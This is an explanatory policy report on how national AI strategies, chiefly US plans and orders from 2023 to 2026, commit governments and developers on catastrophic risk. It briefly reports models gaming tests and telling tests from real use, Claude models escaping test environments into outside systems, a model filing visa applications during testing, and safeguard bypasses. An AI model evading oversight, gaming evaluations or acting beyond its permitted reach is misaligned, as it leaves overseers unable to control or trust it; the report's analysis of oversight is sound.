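# What national AI strategies commit to on catastrophic risk

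## What counts as a commitment in a national AI strategy

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out aims for artificial intelligence and the actions the government plans to take. Governments tend to call it an action plan when it is mainly a list of actions. Much of the text concerns growth, in areas such as research funding, skills, data centres, and the use of AI in hospitals and the armed forces. Some strategies also discuss catastrophic risk, the possibility that a very capable AI system kills large numbers of people or helps someone else to do so. Statements on that subject range from expressions of worry, which commit nobody to anything, to legal duties enforced by fines.

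### Who writes a strategy and whom it binds

The executive branch usually writes the national AI strategy. The Office for AI published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* in September 2021, which the AI Council, a group of outside experts, had helped to shape. The Office also took charge of delivering the strategy and monitoring progress, with a promise to publish indicators regularly. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in January 2025 that gave his advisers 180 days to develop an action plan. The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 policy actions in it.

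A national AI strategy is a government's instruction to itself. Ministers can tell a department to test AI models or write guidance, but companies have to obey only statutes and rules made under them. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2025) accordingly describes the US plan as containing "nonbinding policy goals". On the day the plan was released, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida et al., 2021) says the British strategy can be read primarily as a "signalling" document.

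Governments can still use a plan to impose requirements on organisations outside government, either by attaching conditions to funding or by using an existing statute. The US plan, available in AGORA's public database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes that every institution with federal research funding use only DNA-synthesis suppliers that screen their orders and customers. President Biden used an existing statute in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required AI companies to report on their largest models under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Trump later rescinded the order, which ended the reporting requirement.

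### The risks, the models and the tests

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties, collapse of critical services or lasting loss of human control, caused by misuse of an AI system or by the system itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine sets of frontier AI rules, found that current American state bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. European lawmakers chose a broader term, "systemic risk", which includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Much of what a company does to comply with European law can therefore be unrelated to catastrophic risk.

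When official texts discuss misuse, they repeatedly mention cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. US documents sometimes add explosives and write CBRNE. Many official texts on AI risk leave out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Biden's order did include a version of this in its definition of a dangerous model, one capable of "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

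A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. That level keeps rising, so officials have tried several ways to define it. The 2023 order combined size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) with a dangerous ability. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, based on classified tests of a model's hacking ability.

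Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, before or after release. In EU law it includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and it should happen especially before a model first goes on the market. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the testers may be the developer's own staff or outsiders. The value of a promise to evaluate depends partly on whether evaluation works. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

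Race framing is language that presents AI development as a contest between states that one's own country must win. The US plan opens with the statement that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance", in a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's researchers. Whether strategies with this framing have weaker safety provisions is an empirical question that the wording of an introduction does not settle.

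### How the frontier and the safety institute entered official language

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks, and asked for the shared scientific assessment that Bengio and colleagues now produce. Britain and the United States both set up safety institutes that month. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such institutes in an international network. Leading AI companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which CSIS counts among the lightest-touch of the nine frameworks it compared. Later summits dropped the word "safety" from their names, with Paris hosting an AI Action Summit in 2025 and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit in 2026.

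An AI safety institute is a state body that evaluates advanced models. Companies know far more about their models than any ministry does, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that they could not "mark their own homework". An institute gives the state its own testers. But institutes are generally not regulators, and they see unreleased models only when developers agree to show them. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network and has enforcement powers.

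The British body was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and in October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest change follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The text below uses CAISI for the whole period since June 2025 because most of the relevant documents use that name. The centre's current remit, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, provides for voluntary agreements with developers and a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but does not list loss of control among its examples.

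### Three policies under one name

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments use the term "compute policy" for three largely unrelated things.

Building compute means adding chips, electricity and data centres at home. The US plan has pages on the power grid and proposes spot and forward markets for computing time, like those for commodities. These measures are industrial policy. If they affect catastrophic risk at all, they will most likely do so by bringing more capable models sooner.

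Denying compute means using export controls to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from rival states. This may slow a rival's developers, but it places no new limits on a country's own developers.

Compute oversight, meaning rules that let a state see or limit who uses very large amounts of compute and for what, is the commitment that bears directly on catastrophic risk at home. The order in the Federal Register is still the clearest example, though it is no longer in force. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train had to tell the government about the training, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The rule covered clusters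 in one data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would probably take weeks. The government would have known which clusters were capable of such a training run before anybody started one.

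A compute threshold is attractive because officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it answers. The more progress comes that way, the less a count of training operations indicates about a model's abilities. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the former American one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that developers of models with systemic risk have to notify the Commission. Officials can therefore learn which models are above the threshold, but the law has no matching register of computing clusters.

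Some measures could belong to more than one of these policies. For example, chips that report their location might help a state oversee large training runs. In the US plan, however, the stated purpose of location reporting is to make sure that chips "are not in countries of concern", which makes it a measure of denial.

### Five grades of commitment

A commitment is stronger if it names an actor, describes an action that an outsider could later verify, sets a date or budget, places a duty on developers, and includes a penalty for ignoring that duty. We use these five criteria to sort sentences into five grades.

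| Grade | Named actor | Checkable action | Date or money | Duty on developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | No | No | No | No | No |
| Intention | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Assigned task | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Task with a date or money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |

We grade each sentence separately, because sentences on the same page can have different grades. In its 2021 strategy, the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad, human-like ability whose aims differ from those its makers intended. This is a statement of concern, because it contains no action. Further down the page, the government promised to work with security and defence officials and top researchers to study how to "anticipate and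 prevent catastrophic risks". This is an intention, because it includes an action but doesn't make any office responsible for it or specify what would count as completing it.

The American chip-location proposal is also an intention, but for a different reason. It has named leads, the Department of Commerce and two White House bodies, but they only have to "explore" the use of location features, and one meeting would satisfy that. By contrast, the plan's recommendation that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, is an assigned task, because others can check whether CAISI has done it. However, the task has no deadline, and the developers can decline to take part.

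Trump's order of June 2026 is an example of the next grade of commitment. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified tests for frontier models. He ruled out any mandatory licence for new models in the same section, so the deadline bound only officials.

The legal duty is found in EU law rather than in national strategies. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "shall" perform model evaluation. A provider that breaks the rules on such models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

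### Where the grading is open to dispute

The European duty was a doubtful case for its first year. It began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Although the Commission could not make a company comply during that year, it seems right to call it a legal duty throughout, since a company that ignored it was breaking the law.

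A binding law can also be vague. A requirement to "perform model evaluation" doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and a developer may do the testing in-house. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand documents as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office needs reliable information to judge whether a provider has met its obligations. Until someone requests those documents, outsiders may be unable to tell a thin evaluation from a thorough one.

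A government body can do useful work without power over developers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, CAISI has consistently done rigorous work despite precarious funding and about a tenth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2026 it completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model. A government can learn more about a model by assigning competent people to study it than from a statute that nobody yet enforces, and it can learn still more if the work is well funded. The British effort began in 2023 with £100 million. But CAISI needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and a legal duty matters most when a developer refuses.

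The test on dates can also rank a less important task above a more important one. The US plan has CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks and convene meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. The meetings rank higher because only they have a timetable. The grades measure how tightly a commitment binds a government or a company. How much safety results can be judged only from the record of delivery.

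### Which governments, and why these

A government is included in the comparison if it meets any of three criteria. The United States and China are home to the leading frontier developers. The European Union and South Korea have compute thresholds in law. Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and India founded safety institutes, as did some of the others. These criteria bias the selection, because governments that meet any of them are more likely than most to have thought about catastrophic risk and written something down. A typical national strategy from elsewhere probably commits its government to less.

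## United States: the text of the 2025 AI Action Plan

The American plan of July 2025 replaced Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which had placed duties on AI developers. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal bodies. Trump's plan has almost as many actions, but none requires developers to do anything about safety.

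### The order that Trump revoked

The strictest part of Biden's order was the duty to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to impose it. According to the text in the Federal Register, the duty also applied to companies that intended to build such a model, and they had to keep reporting as the work went on. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself), so a developer that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The reporting section did not empower the Commerce Department to stop a training run.

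Besides the Defense Production Act, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers during a declared emergency. Under an emergency declared over cyberattacks, he had the Commerce Department propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large AI model that could be used for hacking.

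The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the Defense Production Act gave Biden no authority for some of the order's provisions. It cited the act's text and earlier presidents' use of the act in supply and production crises. A future president who used the act to restore the reporting duty would face the same objection.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed writing the reporting duty into its regulations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but raised the minimum network speed for covered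 clusters from the 100 gigabits per second in Biden's order to 300.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 presidential actions he cancelled in a single list, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The list's preamble attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. In March Trump told Congress that the cyberattack emergency remained in effect. The cloud rules therefore still had a legal basis, even though Biden's instruction to write them had been revoked. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 later restored some of the revoked order's tasks in similar form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

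### Twenty-one actions that bear on catastrophic risk

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that more than 10,000 people and organisations responded when the government asked for ideas for the new plan. Three of Trump's senior advisers signed the White House plan: Michael Kratsios on science, David Sacks on AI and Marco Rubio on national security. Their introduction is mostly about winning the race for dominance. They address risk in the last of three principles that apply throughout the plan, writing that the country must prevent misuse and theft of its technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". This is an intention at most, because the principle does not assign the monitoring to anyone.

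The commitments are in the lists of recommended actions that follow. Seven passages relate to catastrophic risk, some only loosely, and they contain 21 distinct actions.

| Passage | Page | Intentions | Assigned tasks | Tasks with a date or money | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | 9–10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations ecosystem | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
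| High-security data centres | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident response | 19 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip export enforcement | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier model evaluations | 22 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biosecurity | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the plan's actions are assigned tasks, a fairly strong level of commitment for a document of this kind. A year later, a reader could check most of them against what the agencies had done.

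### Testing frontier models

The AI Action Plan states on page 22 that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons. Besides testing frontier models with their developers, CAISI has to lead tests of adversaries' AI systems, to look for backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider) and to compare their abilities with those of American systems. It also has to build the tests and keep them up to date, together with the national security agencies and research institutions. The remaining action is to "prioritize" recruiting leading AI researchers. This is only an intention, because the plan gives no number of posts that would show whether an agency has done it.

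The plan justifies the testing on the grounds that risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. On this reasoning, testing is a form of intelligence work that helps the government prepare its defences, and it need not have any consequence for the developer. The passage has no procedure to follow if CAISI finds that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. CAISI could warn the developer, who would still be free to release the model.

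In its section on open models, whose files anyone can download and modify, the AI Action Plan says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Biden's order was more cautious, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to report on such models, including the risk that users would remove their safeguards.

### Biosecurity

A person who uses AI to design a dangerous pathogen still has to make it, and may have to order synthetic DNA. Screening those orders is a useful safeguard because it works whichever AI model the person used. Like the plan, Biden's order made federal research funding conditional on suppliers screening orders, but a supplier could meet that condition by declaring that it followed the government's framework. The AI Action Plan calls for enforcement mechanisms instead.

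The AI Action Plan sets no deadline for its screening rule and does not specify which agency should write it, so one of the plan's most forceful sentences is graded only as an intention. Biden had given his science office 180 days to write the screening framework and the funding agencies another 180 days to add it to their terms. The plan's rule could still become binding quickly, because an agency can add a condition to its grants without waiting for Congress. But a private company or an individual without federal research money could keep buying from suppliers that do not screen.

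The plan also assigns the White House science office the task of bringing government and industry together to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. This is sensible because a buyer rejected by one supplier can otherwise try another. The list ends by repeating, word for word, the instruction on page 22 to build national security evaluations.

### Chips, data centres and emergencies

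The plan proposes to "explore" location checks on advanced chips, but it is firmer about enforcing export controls. The Commerce Department has to set up a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce the controls around the world and to watch for countries through which smugglers might divert chips. The government could then expand end-use monitoring, which means checking that chips are where the buyer said they would be and are used as the buyer said. The plan singles out high-risk countries where the department has no export control officer. These measures do not apply to AI training inside the United States.

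The standards for high-security data centres on page 16 apply only to American facilities that serve the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Good security reduces catastrophic risk because a thief who stole a frontier model could use it without the developer's safeguards. But private companies hold the most capable models. Page 12 calls for the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI to "collaborate" with leading developers on protection against hackers and insiders, a subject on which Biden had required reports.

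The Action Plan comes closest to planning for a disaster on page 19, where it aims to limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure if AI systems fail. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, must work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of emergency response teams. The federal cybersecurity agency's playbooks need new steps, including one for security officers to consult AI officials. The plan assigns both as tasks, but it only states an intention to "encourage" the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. These steps would help an agency deal with a breakdown in its own systems, but none of them would let an official order a company to withdraw or shut down a model that is causing harm.

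### Research on control and evaluation

The research passages in the first part of the plan may have the most long-term value for safety. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It assigns DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to launch a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The government's forthcoming research strategy must prioritise these subjects. Five agencies should also organise a hackathon in which American academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

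The passage on evaluations includes the only one of the 21 actions with a timetable, the twice-yearly meetings. NIST also has to publish guidelines for federal agencies to test AI systems for their own purposes. These help a hospital regulator or a military buyer, but they don't specify which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had asked the government to lead in creating formal standards for how and when developers should measure their systems. The plan supports the science behind such standards and leaves their use to the companies.

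### Dates, money and duties

The plan's safety passages have no deadlines, unlike Biden's order, which sets many of 90, 180 and 270 days. The plan does describe its goals as being for near-term execution. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that Kratsios publicly said he expected the agencies to carry out the policies within six to twelve months. Outsiders can check progress against that timeline, but it did not bind any agency.

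These passages include no budgets either. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that it was unclear how much the government would spend on interpretability and robustness, and warned that the promise might turn out to be "little more than lip service". Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt until about six weeks before. They warned that no statute established the centre and that it would need adequate resources for all its new work.

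Developers have no duty to test their models, to let CAISI test them or to report what they find. The plan would limit federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A similar clause could have required dangerous-capability tests, but the plan does not propose one. It also calls for limiting AI-related federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI regulations, which might discourage states from imposing duties of their own. Bullock doubted that this would have much effect, because he could find hardly any such funding to withhold.

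The plan includes no oversight of domestic training runs and no replacement for the reports that Biden had required on large models and computing clusters. The closest it comes to state control over American compute is a proposal for agreements that give the Department of Defense priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, for the purpose of fighting a war. On page 6, the plan has the intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the plan provides for meaningful oversight of adversaries' AI but little transparency from American developers, whose unreleased models are ahead. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers as a simple first step.

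### Loss of control

Nearly all the dangers in the plan are misuse or foreign threats. The plan does not mention loss of control by name, and its wording is narrower than that of Biden's order, which listed evasion of human oversight as a mark of a dangerous model and requested information about self-replication. Where the plan mentions "malicious behavior" by AI systems, the phrase refers to adversaries' systems.

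METR had urged the government to plan for AI systems that end up with unintended or malign goals, conceal them, and resist attempts to remove them. The final text includes none of this. The research on control and interpretability could still help, since a method that shows why a model acted as it did is useful whatever its original purpose. But the stated purpose of the research is military. Unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, and the signatories want the armed forces to be able to make full use of AI. A programme with that aim might well concentrate on reliability in the field and do little about systems that deliberately deceive their operators.

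Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. Two IAPS researchers, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, thought the plan's focus on beating China played down the danger that powerful AI outside human control might pose to both countries. They proposed that the two governments agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to supervise, such as reasoning written out in human language. The plan's diplomatic section instead covers countering Chinese influence and recruiting allies to American export controls.

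### Two readings of the plan

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk were relieved when they read the plan in July 2025, because they had expected it to ignore the subject. Transformer reported "pleasant surprise" among almost everyone it had spoken to, and Kleinman called parts of the plan a step in the right direction. Bullock listed the frontier evaluation section first among his highlights, and argued that incident planning makes a country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) saw promise in the passages on control and national security risks but objected to the pressure on state regulation.

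Others found nothing enforceable in the plan. CSET remarked that the key proposals "are just that — proposals", limited to what federal agencies can do with their existing tools. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen that the mechanisms were vague and that the plan offered industry subsidies and legal shields with "no real regulatory oversight". The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) praised the plan's ambition but listed interpretability and model behaviour among the high-stakes gaps where the government might have to do more.

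These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first group compared the plan with what it had feared and the second with what a regulator would need. The main disagreement is over whether voluntary cooperation will last. If developers keep giving CAISI access to their models, an assigned task may achieve most of what a legal duty would. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the think tank CNAS, doubted that developers would. They called the plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint", and expected voluntary information-sharing to become inadequate as companies had more to lose from openness. They wanted the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a scheme for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case it was needed.

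The three executive orders Trump signed on the day the plan was published gave the sceptics some support. The orders covered faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and "woke AI" in government. The export order required the Commerce Department to set up its programme within 90 days. Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the plan's security parts would also get orders, since agencies that had lost staff and money would have to choose what to do first.

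## United States: what the government did after the plan

Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models on 2 June 2026, more than ten months after he released the plan. By then federal agencies had spent most of a year working on the plan's recommendations, and a Washington think tank assessed their progress later that summer.

### The audit of August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) sorts the plan's recommendations by what the public record showed on 27 August 2026. It counts 103 recommendations, while AI Law Wiki counted 90. The counts probably differ because one item in the plan can contain more than one instruction.

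| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed public output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Agencies had completed or partly implemented 61 of the 103 recommendations. "Completed" here means only that the agency had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a programme. Most of the evidence consisted of outputs such as guidance, requests for information, funding notices and task forces. The auditors found much less evidence that agencies and their partners had spent the money, trained the workers or built the infrastructure. Outsiders could not verify any work on nearly a third of the recommendations, though some of that work may be secret.

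The parts of the plan about growth also had gaps. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or added electricity that it could credit to the plan, although the White House cared about both. In January 2026 Kratsios, the president's science director, summarised the plan to a House committee as three priorities, none of which was testing models for dangerous abilities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

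Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that required construction, money from Congress, sustained cooperation between departments or the agreement of companies. This matters for catastrophic risk because CAISI cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer agrees.

### CAISI's evaluations and agreements

Model evaluation is the safety task with the most visible results. By late August CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center took these as evidence of a working evaluation programme. All three models are Chinese, so CAISI has publicly carried out the plan's instruction to test adversaries' systems, but its work on American models is much less visible.

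CAISI relies on agreements with developers to evaluate American models. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026 and has completed more than 40 evaluations. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier company. Developers also remain free to decline to take part, or to release a model that has tested badly.

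The Wilson Center found no public record of other agencies using CAISI's findings when they bought AI systems or protected critical infrastructure. It suggested that industry confusion about the relevance of benchmarks could explain this. A simpler explanation is that the plan never told any agency to act on the findings. An evaluation may still help if the developer reads it and fixes the problem, but the public cannot check whether that happened.

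### DNA orders and secure data centres

The plan's forceful sentence on DNA synthesis has had few publicly visible results. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide rule with the enforcement mechanisms the plan called for. The Biden administration's 2024 framework still applies, so the government still relies on suppliers to attest that they screen orders, report suspicious ones, keep records and protect their systems.

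The auditors also found no sign that the White House science office had set up a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. They acknowledged that some work might not be public, but secrecy would be a poor excuse here because suppliers and their customers would have to know about a screening rule to follow it.

The government has done more on data-centre security. NIST issued a first draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, mainly to speed up the national security agencies' use of frontier models. It also directed the agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and to work with companies on protecting data centres. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and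 controllable". This requirement continues the plan's military interest in control, and it applies only to systems the government itself uses.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order of 2 June 2026 deals with one danger, cyberattack. It uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold, and it had officials design a procedure for handling such models before release. The text on the White House site provides for these steps:

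1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmarking process to measure hacking ability and set the threshold.
2. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it qualifies.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
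5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The second step is voluntary, and the rest depends on whether the developer takes it. The 30 days are a maximum, so a much shorter review would also comply. The order doesn't specify what happens if the result is bad. Officials who found a model alarming could tell its developer and try to steer early access towards organisations with something to defend. The order rules out reading the section as authorising the obvious next measure, "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

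The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short. Joining could bring developers closer cooperation with the security agencies, but they have reason to hesitate because they could also face probing questions about a model's design, training data and adversarial test results. A government system holding sensitive details about frontier models would also be a target for spies.

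Using a cyber benchmark to define covered frontier models also leaves a gap. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that deceives its operators, would not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, meaning work such as aligning systems with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats.

The government has not published the framework for developers, which was due by 1 August, so outsiders cannot compare its terms with the order. Several other tasks had a 30-day limit, including setting up a clearinghouse, run with industry, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The order relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

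### An export control on an American model

Also in June, the administration took the much more forceful step of imposing a temporary export control on Anthropic's new model, after the company's partners reported ways to get round its safeguards. The control limited access by people who were not US persons. The Congressional Research Service described it as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to the model. The Wilson Center cites people involved in discussions with the White House as saying that Anthropic's leaders had called the system an "unstoppable weapon" in March.

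Neither the plan nor the June order had provided for this. The order's ban on licensing limits only what its own section can authorise and does not affect powers under other laws. The government could therefore use export law to act against a particular model within weeks of promising not to license models. Export law is awkward for this purpose because it depends on who is using a model, so it would not keep one from an American criminal, who is a US person.

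The episode may also affect the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such measures influence companies' compliance. A developer that expects frank disclosure to lead to an export control has a reason to disclose less. It could instead decide to show officials its model early, before they learn of a weakness from someone else. There is too little evidence so far to say which effect is stronger.

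### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

A series of incidents then shifted attention from what criminals might do with a model to what models did during their developers' own tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. On 29 September 2026 Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House, where he and six of them signed a short statement on safety.

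The White House called the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, while the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

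Much of the text came from the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. He circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Stan (2026) gives this account in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, drawing on reporting by Semafor and Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials had also helped shape the wording.

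Each company promised four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers.

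The first layer goes further than the plan or the June order by addressing models that misbehave without anyone misusing them. It also covers training, when a model may already be dangerous even though nobody outside the company can use it. But the standard is loose, because the companies did not say how much monitoring is enough or what they would do with a model whose alignment looked doubtful.

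The September text set no penalties or timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

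### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman, and within days of the announcement the task force told AI companies to report any such rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

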